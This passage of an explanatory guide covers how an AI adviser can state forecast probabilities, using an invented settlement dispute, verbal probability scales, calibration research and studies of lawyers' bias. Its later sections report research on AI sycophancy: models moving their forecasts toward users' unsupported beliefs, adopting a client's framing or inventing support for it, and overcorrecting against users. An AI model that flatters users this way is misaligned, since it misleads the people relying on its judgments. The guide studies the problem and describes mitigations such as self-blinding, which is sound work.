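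Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix a meaning for each expression. They started with eleven phrases, but neither the evidence nor the readers could support such fine distinctions. They settled on five:

- Almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- Probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- Chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- Probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

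Kent wanted writers to use "possible" only for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". He also thought that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, and that calling it "improbable" sounds more dismissive than the writer intends. The same would be true of calling the customer's 35% "improbable".

### The scale in ICD 203

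US intelligence analysts now use a standard scale from ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). This directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The last column shows where the adviser's three forecasts would fall.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability | Adviser's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | |
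| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | $380,000 offer (10%) |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | $300,000 offer (35%) |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | $240,000 offer (60%) |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | |

A shared scale helps only if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the writers could have meant, along with a best estimate. They then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% would share 10 points with the official range of 5–20%, out of a combined span of 19 points, for an overlap of 53%.

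| How people saw the official ranges | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| Through a link to the full table | 39% |
| By hovering over the phrase | 40% |
| In brackets beside the phrase | 66% |

Only about half the people who could look up a probability word through a link or pop-up did so even once. An adviser should therefore put the number in the same sentence as the word, not in a glossary.

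People understood "unlikely" worst of the four phrases tested. Their average best estimate was 29% when they read it in a report and 22% when they saw the word alone. A supplier who reads that acceptance is "unlikely" will probably imagine a figure well below 35%.

Two phrases can also lead to different decisions even when people assign them the same probability. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" of it being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned both phrases the same probability. The adviser can reduce this effect by stating the chance of each outcome, such as a 35% chance that the customer accepts and a 65% chance that it doesn't.

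Language models interpret some of these words differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions into numbers and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but they put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people, and most also rated "unlikely" higher than people do. A model could therefore write "unlikely" for a chance of one in three, and its reader could take it to mean one in five. A model can also misread a person's words, so if the supplier reports that its lawyer thinks a settlement is "possible", the adviser should ask for the lawyer's number.

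### Does a percentage claim too much?

Some of Kent's colleagues objected that odds gave language a bogus precision. An adviser can't really tell a 35% chance from a 36% one, and a user may assume that someone measured the figure. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit had the same worry during a trial from 2004 to 2011, when their reports began to include phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, the analyst who promoted the change reported that staff got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them, though this is only his account of his own project.

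Leaving out the number adds doubt about what the writer meant without making the forecast any less uncertain. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in their assessment. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, note that David Gray, one of the generals involved, still regretted in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures. Gray considered the misreading of "fair" a key misunderstanding in the project.

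The Brier score gives a way to compare the two risks. If an event has probability p and the reader acts as if it were r, the reader's expected score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, and the second is the cost of using the wrong number. If the true chance is 35%, the added cost is:

- 0.0004 for a reader who thinks it is 33%
- 0.017 for a reader who hears "unlikely" and thinks of 22%
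- 0.20 for a reader who hears "a real possibility" and thinks of 80%

Rounding to the nearest 5% therefore barely reduces a forecast's accuracy, while a misunderstood phrase can leave the reader with a very different estimate. The objection does hold for decimals. The adviser's estimate comes from 8 acceptances in 23 offers, or 34.8%, and 23 offers are too few to justify the decimal.

Rounding probabilities to verbal categories loses information. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the precision of common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

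A precise number can still be badly calibrated. According to The Japan Times' *Decision maker be careful of loudest voices* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners and found that the officials tended to be overconfident. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that language models were also overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Percentages at least let people find such errors by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

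### Why two 35% forecasts can differ

A probability describes how likely an event is, while *confidence* describes how well founded that estimate is. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that acceptance is unlikely", for example, may remember only "high confidence" and "acceptance".

Suppose a second adviser works for an insurer that has made 2,000 similar offers, of which 700 were accepted. Both advisers forecast a 35% chance of acceptance. Each then learns of ten more similar offers, six of which were accepted.

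| | Supplier's adviser | Insurer's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Past acceptances | 8 of 23 | 700 of 2,000 |
| Forecast | 35% | 35% |
| 95% interval | 19% to 55% | 33% to 37% |
| Forecast after ten more offers | 14 of 33, or 42% | 706 of 2,010, or 35% |

The same news about how often companies accept moves one forecast by seven points and the other hardly at all. But if each adviser learns a fact about its own counterpart that is three times as likely before an acceptance as before any other reply, Bayes' rule raises both forecasts from 35% to 62%. An adviser with few past cases therefore has no reason to react more strongly to such a fact than an adviser with many.

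Forecasts also differ in how much the forecaster could still learn before the deadline. The customer can't accept without its insurer's consent, and the adviser puts the chance of that consent at 55%. If the insurer refuses, the forecast falls to about zero. If it agrees, the forecast should rise to 0.35 / 0.55, or about 64%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average out to today's:

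0.55 × 64% + 0.45 × 0% ≈ 35%

An adviser would contradict its own forecast if it said that the insurer's agreement would move the forecast to 90% but left its other figures unchanged. With those figures, today's forecast would have to be about 50%.

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) separates confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. In the paper's experiments, each part had a different effect on how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions, and people with little experience could tell the parts apart.

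On its own, "moderate confidence" could refer to any of the three. Intelligence agencies have often left such labels unexplained, including in their flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, according to a research note from National Intelligence University. The adviser should give the reason instead, such as "this rests on only 23 past offers".

### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

An AI adviser can probably give probabilities without users thinking less of it. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might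 Be Better Than Overconfidence*, one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 later studies of whether people follow such advice, with 17,615 participants and mostly on sports results. In a typical study, participants predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Some also learned that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's for a cash bonus. Across the sports studies, they chose the adviser's prediction about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range.

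The effect is small and didn't depend on whether the advice was good, so a range can make a bad forecast more persuasive too. The adviser should give a range only if it can explain where it came from. These studies used ranges for quantities such as points scored. None showed people a range around a probability, such as 19% to 55%, which is harder to understand.

Gaertig and Simmons also review earlier research in which people preferred overconfident advisers, at least when they couldn't easily check the advisers' accuracy. The supplier can't easily check either, because it has one lawsuit and will see only one outcome. The adviser can still sound sure about what it knows. Instead of "I'm not sure they'll accept," it can say "There is a 35% chance that the customer accepts," which gives the supplier a number to plan with.

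### What models know and what users hear

Users often can't tell from a model's wording how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

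The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5. People who had read the models' explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their wording didn't convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which an explanation's opening words ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate. Their own answers to the questions did not improve.

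Adding a percentage can create new misunderstandings. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the label to mean an 85% chance that the answer was correct. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One believed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

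In a forecast, "35% confident" could also mean that the adviser has little faith in its own number. The adviser should therefore name the event every time, as in "a 35% chance that the customer accepts by 29 January".

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who each saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some answers carried a confidence marker in the form of a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. This small difference suggests that adding a marker to a fluent answer does little by itself to change how accurate people think the answer is. An adviser should make the probability the main content of its answer instead of adding it as a label underneath.

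Models may also leave out the uncertainty when users most need it, such as when a supplier could go bankrupt if it loses the lawsuit. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favoured decisive answers over hedged ones and were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious.

### A complete forecast for the $300,000 offer

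The adviser could write:

> If your lawyer emails the $300,000 offer on 8 January, there is a 35% chance that the customer accepts in writing by 5 p.m. Chicago time on 29 January. A counter-offer is slightly more likely, at 40%. Companies accepted 10 of 40 similar offers (25%). I went higher because the customer's lawyer asked for an invoice-by-invoice breakdown, and companies accepted 8 of the 23 offers that followed such a request (35%). With so few offers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 55%. The new finance director and the $18,000 payment in 2023 made almost no difference to my forecast. The strongest reason I may be wrong is that your customer needs its insurer's consent, and the firm's records don't show how many of the other companies needed anyone's consent. If few did, 35% is too high. If the insurer agrees to contribute, I would raise the forecast to about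 65%. If it refuses, I would lower it to nearly zero. A friendly call from the customer's lawyer wouldn't change the forecast.

A poor version might read:

> There's a real possibility they'll settle. Companies in this position often prefer to avoid the cost of a trial, the request for a breakdown is encouraging, and they moved quickly in 2023. But litigation is unpredictable, and a lot depends on the new finance director. I'm fairly confident that $300,000 is a reasonable offer.

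Each sentence sounds sensible, and a lawyer might well say any of them. The table explains what goes wrong.

| Poor version | Problem | Complete version |
|---|---|---|
| "A real possibility" | Could mean anything from 22% to 89% | 35% |
| "They'll settle" | Covers any sum at any time | This offer, accepted in writing by a deadline |
| "Often prefer to avoid" a trial | Gives a motive that applies to almost every defendant, with no count of what they did | 10 of 40 similar offers |
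| "An encouraging sign" | Doesn't say how encouraging, or that companies also ask before refusing | 8 of 10 acceptances, 15 of 30 other outcomes |
| "Moved quickly in 2023" | Leaves out that the bill was for $18,000 | Gives the sum and says it hardly matters |
| "Litigation is unpredictable" | Applies to every lawsuit, so it can't help with this one | Names the insurer and says which way the error would go |
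| "A lot depends on" the director | Doesn't say what to look for | States what news would change the number, and by how much |
| "Fairly confident" | Refers to the price, but sounds like the chance of acceptance | Gives the probability and the evidence for it in separate paragraphs |

The poor version also can't be proved wrong. If the customer pays, the adviser can say it mentioned a real possibility, and if the customer refuses, it can say it warned that litigation is unpredictable. Either way, the supplier wouldn't learn whether to trust the next forecast.

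The complete version should begin with the number, the event and the deadline, so that a supplier who stops after one paragraph still has them. ICD 203 likewise asks analysts to put the main message first. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, so the adviser should cut any sentence that doesn't help the supplier judge or use the forecast. Nobody has tested whether a paragraph on why the forecast may be wrong offsets the effect of length.

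### When a short answer is enough

Most questions don't need five paragraphs. The people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed were often content with a simple "high confidence" on straightforward questions, and wanted percentages for complicated or consequential ones. If the supplier asks in passing about $380,000, the adviser can reply:

> Very unlikely, about 10%. Even on your own odds, that is $25,000 more than the customer expects a trial to cost.

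A short answer works here because doubling the estimate would still leave refusal or a counter-offer far more likely than acceptance. It also works when the supplier is only exploring prices and hasn't decided to send anything. The adviser should give the full version before the supplier makes an offer it can't easily withdraw, or when the forecast is far from what the supplier believes, such as a forecast of 35% when the supplier believes 80%.

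Once the supplier has read the full forecast, updates can be brief. ICD 203 requires analysts to say whether a judgment has changed since the last report and why. If the supplier asks again on Thursday, "Still 35%, nothing new since Monday" is a complete answer. If the forecast has changed, the adviser might write, "About 65%, up from 35%, because the insurer has agreed to contribute."

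## When the user wants a different answer

The supplier reads the forecast for the $300,000 offer and replies, "You're far too cautious. It's 80%." The supplier may believe this partly because it is the party suing, and the adviser may raise its own figure because the supplier wants it higher. Attempts to correct a litigant's bias have had mixed results in experiments. The adviser's bias is easier to control, because the adviser can make a forecast without seeing the user's opinion.

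### How taking a side changes a prediction

*Role-induced bias* is the shift in people's predictions towards the side they have taken or been assigned. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested how quickly it appears. At two leading US law schools, 391 students held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student represented the government, which was asking the Court to overturn a ruling, another represented the defendant, and the third played a justice. Spamann assigned the roles effectively at random, and each student predicted who would win after the argument ended.

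About 50% of the students assigned to argue for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those assigned to argue for the defendant and 40% of the "justices". Most of the students had learned their role less than 40 minutes earlier. A class that had five days to prepare also showed a gap of about 30 points. As Spamann notes, a gap of that size could arise even if 70% of the students were unbiased, so the adviser can't assume a user is wrong just because the user has a side.

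Half an hour of preparation was also enough to bias students in earlier experiments by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, which Spamann reviews. Students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute about facts tended to overestimate the strength of their own case, and this led to deadlock in the bargaining. Another team later replicated the work. Babcock and Loewenstein's review of their own studies, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), traces the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also found it in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

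Practising lawyers are overconfident about real cases too. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers across the United States to pick a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, name the minimum result they would count as a win, and estimate their chance of getting it. The researchers later learned how 481 of the cases ended.

| Lawyer's role | Average estimate | Met the goal |
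|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff's lawyer | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant's lawyer | 65% | 63% |
| Criminal prosecutor | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defence lawyer | 50% | 44% |
| All | 64% | 57% |

The supplier is a civil plaintiff, and lawyers for civil plaintiffs had the largest gap. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better calibrated than newer ones. The survey can't show how much of the gap comes from taking a side, because lawyers choose their clients and set their own goals. The researchers also lost track of 44% of the lawyers who made predictions, mostly because trials were postponed.

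The errors were largest at the extremes. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27% but met their goals 48% of the time. Estimates between 46% and 65% were about right. The most confident civil lawyers gave an average estimate of 81% but met their goals 63% of the time.

That last group still did slightly better than civil lawyers as a whole, who succeeded 57% of the time, so their confidence contained some information. The adviser can measure it with the odds from the section on base rates:

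- All civil lawyers: 0.567 / 0.433 = 1.31
- The most confident: 0.626 / 0.374 = 1.67
- Likelihood ratio: 1.67 / 1.31 ≈ 1.28

If the supplier's confidence were as informative as the lawyers', it would raise the adviser's forecast from 35% to about 41%. That increase is probably too large, because the lawyers were predicting their own success, and the supplier's confidence rests mainly on the 2023 payment, which the adviser has already considered. The adviser therefore leaves the forecast at 35% and asks what else the supplier knows.

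### Correcting the user's bias

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the bias. The table compares the two studies above with two others that Spamann describes, one by Babcock and colleagues and one by Mark Schweizer.

| Remedy | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the weaknesses of your own case before negotiating | Participants playing litigants (Babcock) | Removed the bias and the deadlocks it caused |
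| Give reasons why you might miss your goal before estimating your chances | Lawyers with real cases (Goodman-Delahunty) | Average estimate 64%, the same as without it |
| Read a reminder to predict as a "neutral, sober observer" | Law students (Spamann) | Gap of 26 points, compared with 31 without it |
| Estimate each part of a Bayesian calculation separately, then see the result | Non-lawyers (Schweizer) | Removed the bias |

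The small difference in Spamann's test could easily be due to chance. Few students got the reminder, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit either.

It isn't clear why listing weaknesses helped Babcock's participants but not the lawyers. Some lawyers may not have listed weaknesses in their case at all. A quarter of those who gave reasons put judges and juries first, for example because they are unpredictable, which isn't a weakness in the case itself. Only 3% put the lawyers on either side first, and eighteen lawyers declined to give any reason. Lawyers also need to sound confident in their work, unlike participants playing litigants. None of these studies tested the explanations against each other.

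The adviser should therefore ask the supplier for something more specific than possible reasons for failure, such as which document the customer's lawyer would show the judge first. It can also ask again how many of ten refusing companies would have looked like this one. That resembles Schweizer's remedy, because the supplier estimates one part of the calculation and then sees what it implies. Asking the supplier to "try to be objective" is unlikely to help.

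### How far models move towards the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user believes or wants. A model should change its answer when the user supplies evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy about facts as giving too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion. When a prompt included both the user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, the models agreed with the source more often.

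Early tests found that models gave users' opinions far too much weight. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) showed four models, all now old, the beginnings of 800 conversations and asked how each conversation would end. Some were negotiations that might or might not lead to a deal. Accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points when a user suggested the wrong answer and rose by 18 to 42 points when a user suggested the right one.

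The effect was weaker on factual questions, where wrong suggestions lowered the scores of the models tested by between 7 and 20 points. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that forecasts are more vulnerable because the outcome really is uncertain. Only 1.5% of the explanations they examined mentioned the user's suggestion. People who read explanations from one negotiation dataset found those written after a wrong suggestion about as convincing as the others. A supplier therefore can't expect to detect sycophancy by reading the adviser's reasons.

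The researchers also estimated the probability P that a model's answer was right, using its internal confidence Z. The usual formula is

log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + β

where past answers determine α and β. They added terms for the user's behaviour u, which records whether the user made a suggestion and how sure the user sounded:

log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + β + γ₁·u + Z(γ₂·u)

When users' stated confidence matched how often they were right, the best version of the new formula explained 5% of the variation in whether answers were correct, while the usual formula explained none. When users' confidence was unreliable, the new formula hardly helped. By the same reasoning, the supplier's "80%" is useful to the adviser only if the supplier has a record of being right when it sounds sure.

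Later tests of other models found the same weakness. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research on seven model families in which a plain statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 64% of the time on average.

Recent models differ widely. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's expressed belief follows the user's. They wrote prompts about 349 claims, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced but offered no new evidence. Other models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each answer conveyed. For every claim, the researchers fitted a line:

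log-odds of the model's belief = a + b × log-odds of the user's belief

The Pander Score is the average of b, multiplied by 100. At a score of 0, the user's opinion makes no difference. At 20, the model moves about a fifth as far as the user, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

The table applies the scores of some leading models from August 2026 to the invented dispute. Suppose a model would tell an undecided user that the chance of acceptance is 35%. If the user instead believes the chance is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, a model with a score of 28 multiplies its own odds by 4^0.28, or about 1.47, which raises its forecast to 44%.

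| Model | Score in conversation | Forecast for a user who believes 80% | Score when given a task | Forecast for the same user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 35% | 19 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 37% | 18 | 41% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 40% | 34 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 40% | 65 | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 44% | 70 | 59% |

The last two columns cover prompts in which the user assigns a task, such as writing a report, instead of discussing the claim. All 18 models in the study followed the user more closely on tasks than in discussions.

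These forecasts only illustrate the size of the scores. The tests used general claims and single messages, so they don't show how a model behaves in a long argument about a lawsuit. The scores also depend on which model grades the answers. One grader gave every model a task score 6 to 34 points higher than the other grader did.

A model can also accept the user's version of events without repeating the user's number. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models as lawyers in consultations, found that they could adopt a client's framing or invent support for a theory that favoured the client. An adviser with this fault might never say "80%" to the supplier, but might still explain at length, without evidence, why new finance directors like to clear old debts.

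### What sycophantic advice does to decisions

Sycophantic advice doesn't always push people further in the direction they were leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes and others without a chat.

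On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, the decisions of people with opposite leanings moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with decisions made without a chat. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that such a chatbot would push these people further apart. When the chatbot was told to be more supportive, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and this convergence almost disappeared, but the chatbot still didn't push people further apart.

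Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference small enough to be chance. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), by contrast, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

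The two results are compatible, because Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and people may like some validation without wanting more of it. That chatbot was fairly typical, since all 102 other models Conlon and Schwardmann tested raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it.

The experiment is only limited reassurance for the supplier, because the chats were short and no participant had spent two years in a lawsuit. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect AI advice to be sycophantic and adjust for it. If so, a supplier used to flattery might take an honest 35% as a polite way of saying 20%. The adviser can reduce that risk by explaining that it made the forecast before it saw the supplier's estimate.

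Sycophancy may do more harm in personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic model also made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with a model designed not to be sycophantic, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better without AI. Still, a supplier told only that it has behaved perfectly may be less willing to compromise.

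### Forecast before reading the user's view

Telling a model to disregard the user's opinion isn't enough. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes, such as flatmates quarrelling over washing up, with accounts from both people. They asked GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B which side each would take, then swapped the labels "my side" and "their side" and asked again. A fair judge would have sided with the same person both times, but on average each model favoured whichever person was the user.

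When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ignore which person was the user, its bias shrank but did not disappear. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. A better method was to give a fresh copy of the model both accounts under neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and then show the copy's answer to the original model. GPT-4.1 adopted that answer 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Both did so more often when the answer favoured the user, so some bias remained.

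These are old models, but the method doesn't depend on a model's ability to resist the user. The fresh copy can't be swayed by an opinion it never sees. The adviser can apply the method in four steps:

1. Separate the facts in the user's message from the opinions. "The customer paid an $18,000 bill six days after we threatened to sue" is a fact. "They'll fold" and "It's 80%" are opinions.
2. Give a fresh copy of the model the facts, the law firm's records and the question. Call the parties Company A and Company B, and don't say which one is asking.
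3. Save the copy's forecast before continuing the conversation.
4. Read the user's view, and change the saved forecast only for a new fact or a specific error in the original work.

The first step needs a check because a careless summary can remove facts along with opinions. When Christian and Mazor let the models write their own requests to fresh copies of themselves, the models often left out necessary information. The adviser should therefore show the supplier the list of facts and ask for corrections.

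The list may also be one-sided, since the supplier chose what to mention. Hiding the supplier's identity doesn't fix this. The adviser should ask what the customer's lawyer would add, and include any complaints about the goods.

The adviser should also record the supplier's 80% estimate, because people misremember their own predictions. In the lawyers' survey, 66% said afterwards that they had met their minimum goal, but Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that 57% had met the goal they originally stated. A written record keeps the supplier from later believing that it expected a refusal all along.

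### Ask the same question from each side

The adviser can check for sycophancy by giving the same facts to three fresh copies of the model and changing only who is asking.

| Who is asking | Question | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Will the customer accept our $300,000 offer by 29 January? | 47% |
| The customer | Will we accept the supplier's $300,000 offer by 29 January? | 30% |
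| Nobody identified | Will Company B accept Company A's $300,000 offer by 29 January? | 35% |

In this invented result, all three copies had the same evidence, so it can't explain the 17-point gap. The adviser should use the third forecast and look for the cause of the gap. Perhaps the first copy treated the request for an invoice breakdown as preparation to pay, and the second treated it as preparation for trial. The adviser can use the firm's records to settle what the request meant.

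Answers also vary between runs, so the adviser should ask each question several times, keep the wording otherwise the same, and compare the averages. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which changing the pronouns or tone could reverse a model's judgment of a personal dispute.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar check, reporting how often a model agreed with users on opposite sides of a question. On cats versus dogs, it agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 95%. On the shape of the Earth, the figures were 0% and 100%. A settlement forecast can't yet be checked against the outcome, so a model that rejects false claims about established facts could still tell both parties what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a version for moral judgments,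 in which a model is sycophantic if it tells both sides of the same quarrel that they weren't at fault.

Matching answers show only that the forecast doesn't depend on who is asking. If the facts leave out the insurer, all three copies could agree on 60% and be wrong. The adviser also has to keep the facts identical across the copies, because a real employee of the customer might know what the insurer has decided, and that would be a good reason for a different forecast.

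### Record what caused each change

Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. An adviser might raise its forecast from 35% to 40%, then 45%, then 50% over four messages, with each step small enough to seem reasonable. Keeping a record of each forecast makes the total change visible.

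| Date | What the supplier said | New fact | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Asked for a forecast | First forecast, based on the firm's records | 35% |
| 4 January | "It's 80%" | None | 35% |
| 5 January | "My lawyer agrees with me" | None yet; adviser asks for the lawyer's reasons | 35% |
| 6 January | The insurer has agreed to contribute | Insurer's consent | 65% |

If the "new fact" column contains "none", the forecast should stay the same. The main exception is a mistake in the forecast. Suppose the supplier points out that the firm withdrew five of its 40 past offers before the companies could answer. Those offers don't belong in the count, so the base rate becomes 10 out of 35, or 29%. The adviser should record the correction and recalculate the effect of the breakdown request on the remaining cases.

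Where possible, the adviser should decide how much a fact would matter before learning whether it is true. The full forecast did this for the insurer's agreement, so when the news arrives, the adviser can use the 65% regardless of how much the supplier wants a higher figure.

### Answering a user who insists on 80%

Suppose the supplier writes, "I've dealt with this company for six years and I know how they think. It's 80%." Real knowledge may lie behind this, but the message gives the adviser no new fact to weigh. The adviser could reply:

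> My forecast is still 35%. You may know things about this company that aren't in the file. Apart from the 2023 payment, what have they done that a company planning to refuse would rarely do? For me to move to 80%, the new evidence would have to be about 7.5 times as likely if the company will accept as if it won't. I made my forecast before I saw yours. I've recorded both, so we can compare them with what happens by 29 January.

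In this reply, the adviser tells the supplier what kind of information would change the number, without apologising or offering a compromise. If the supplier repeats that it's 80%, the adviser can answer, "It's still 35%, but tell me if you remember anything specific."

On 6 January the supplier returns with a fact. The insurer's claims manager has emailed the supplier's lawyer to say that the insurer will pay half of a $300,000 settlement. The adviser could reply:

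> That raises my forecast from 35% to about 65%. The customer can't accept without its insurer, and I said on Monday that the insurer's agreement would have this effect. I'm not at 80% because the finance director still has to recommend the payment and the board has to approve it. Could you send me the email? If it says only that the insurer is "considering" a contribution, my forecast will be lower. If the board has already approved the payment, I would go well above 80%.

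The adviser shouldn't add that the supplier was right all along. The insurer's decision was unknown on Monday, and a forecast of 65% on Wednesday doesn't show that 80% was correct two days earlier.

The adviser may also doubt whether the supplier has read the email correctly. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that the supplier has misread an email that reveals nothing about the insurer's decision. The forecast until it sees the email is then

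0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 35% ≈ 58%

### Disagreeing too much

An adviser that always resists the user makes the opposite mistake. GPT-4.1 did this when Christian and Mazor told it not to be sycophantic. If an adviser routinely subtracts 20 points from the user's estimate, it will tell a supplier who believes 80% that the chance is 60%, and one who believes 30% that it is 10%, although the evidence is the same. The forecast should be 35% whether the supplier believes 80%, 10% or gives no opinion. The adviser can check for this bias by giving fresh copies of itself the same facts with different stated beliefs.

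Splitting the difference isn't a fair compromise either, because the supplier could raise the forecast just by exaggerating. Halfway between 35% and 80% is 57.5%, but a supplier who claimed to be 100% sure would get 67.5%.

An adviser can also give way by becoming vague. Suppose it forecasts a 10% chance that the customer accepts $380,000, the supplier objects, and the adviser answers that it's "really hard to say". It hasn't adopted the supplier's 80%, but the supplier could reasonably take the answer to mean 50%. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions Derived from Online Search Queries* (2026) similarly argues that a model that moves from a correct factual answer to uncertainty has failed to keep a correct judgment, even though it hasn't accepted the user's mistake.

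The same paper reviews evidence that efforts to reduce sycophancy may disrupt answers that were correct to begin with, or limit a model's use of correct information from the user. Users often know something useful. In the 2024 forecasting tests, correct suggestions made the models much more accurate, and a model that ignored its users would have lost that benefit. Botas and colleagues also warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test while failing to respond to new evidence.

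When the user is right, the adviser should agree plainly. If the supplier says that $240,000 is more likely than not to succeed, the adviser can answer, "Yes, I'd say 60%." It doesn't need to find an objection to prove its independence. If it attaches a warning to every agreement, the supplier will have trouble noticing the warning about the insurer.

### When the user wants an advocate

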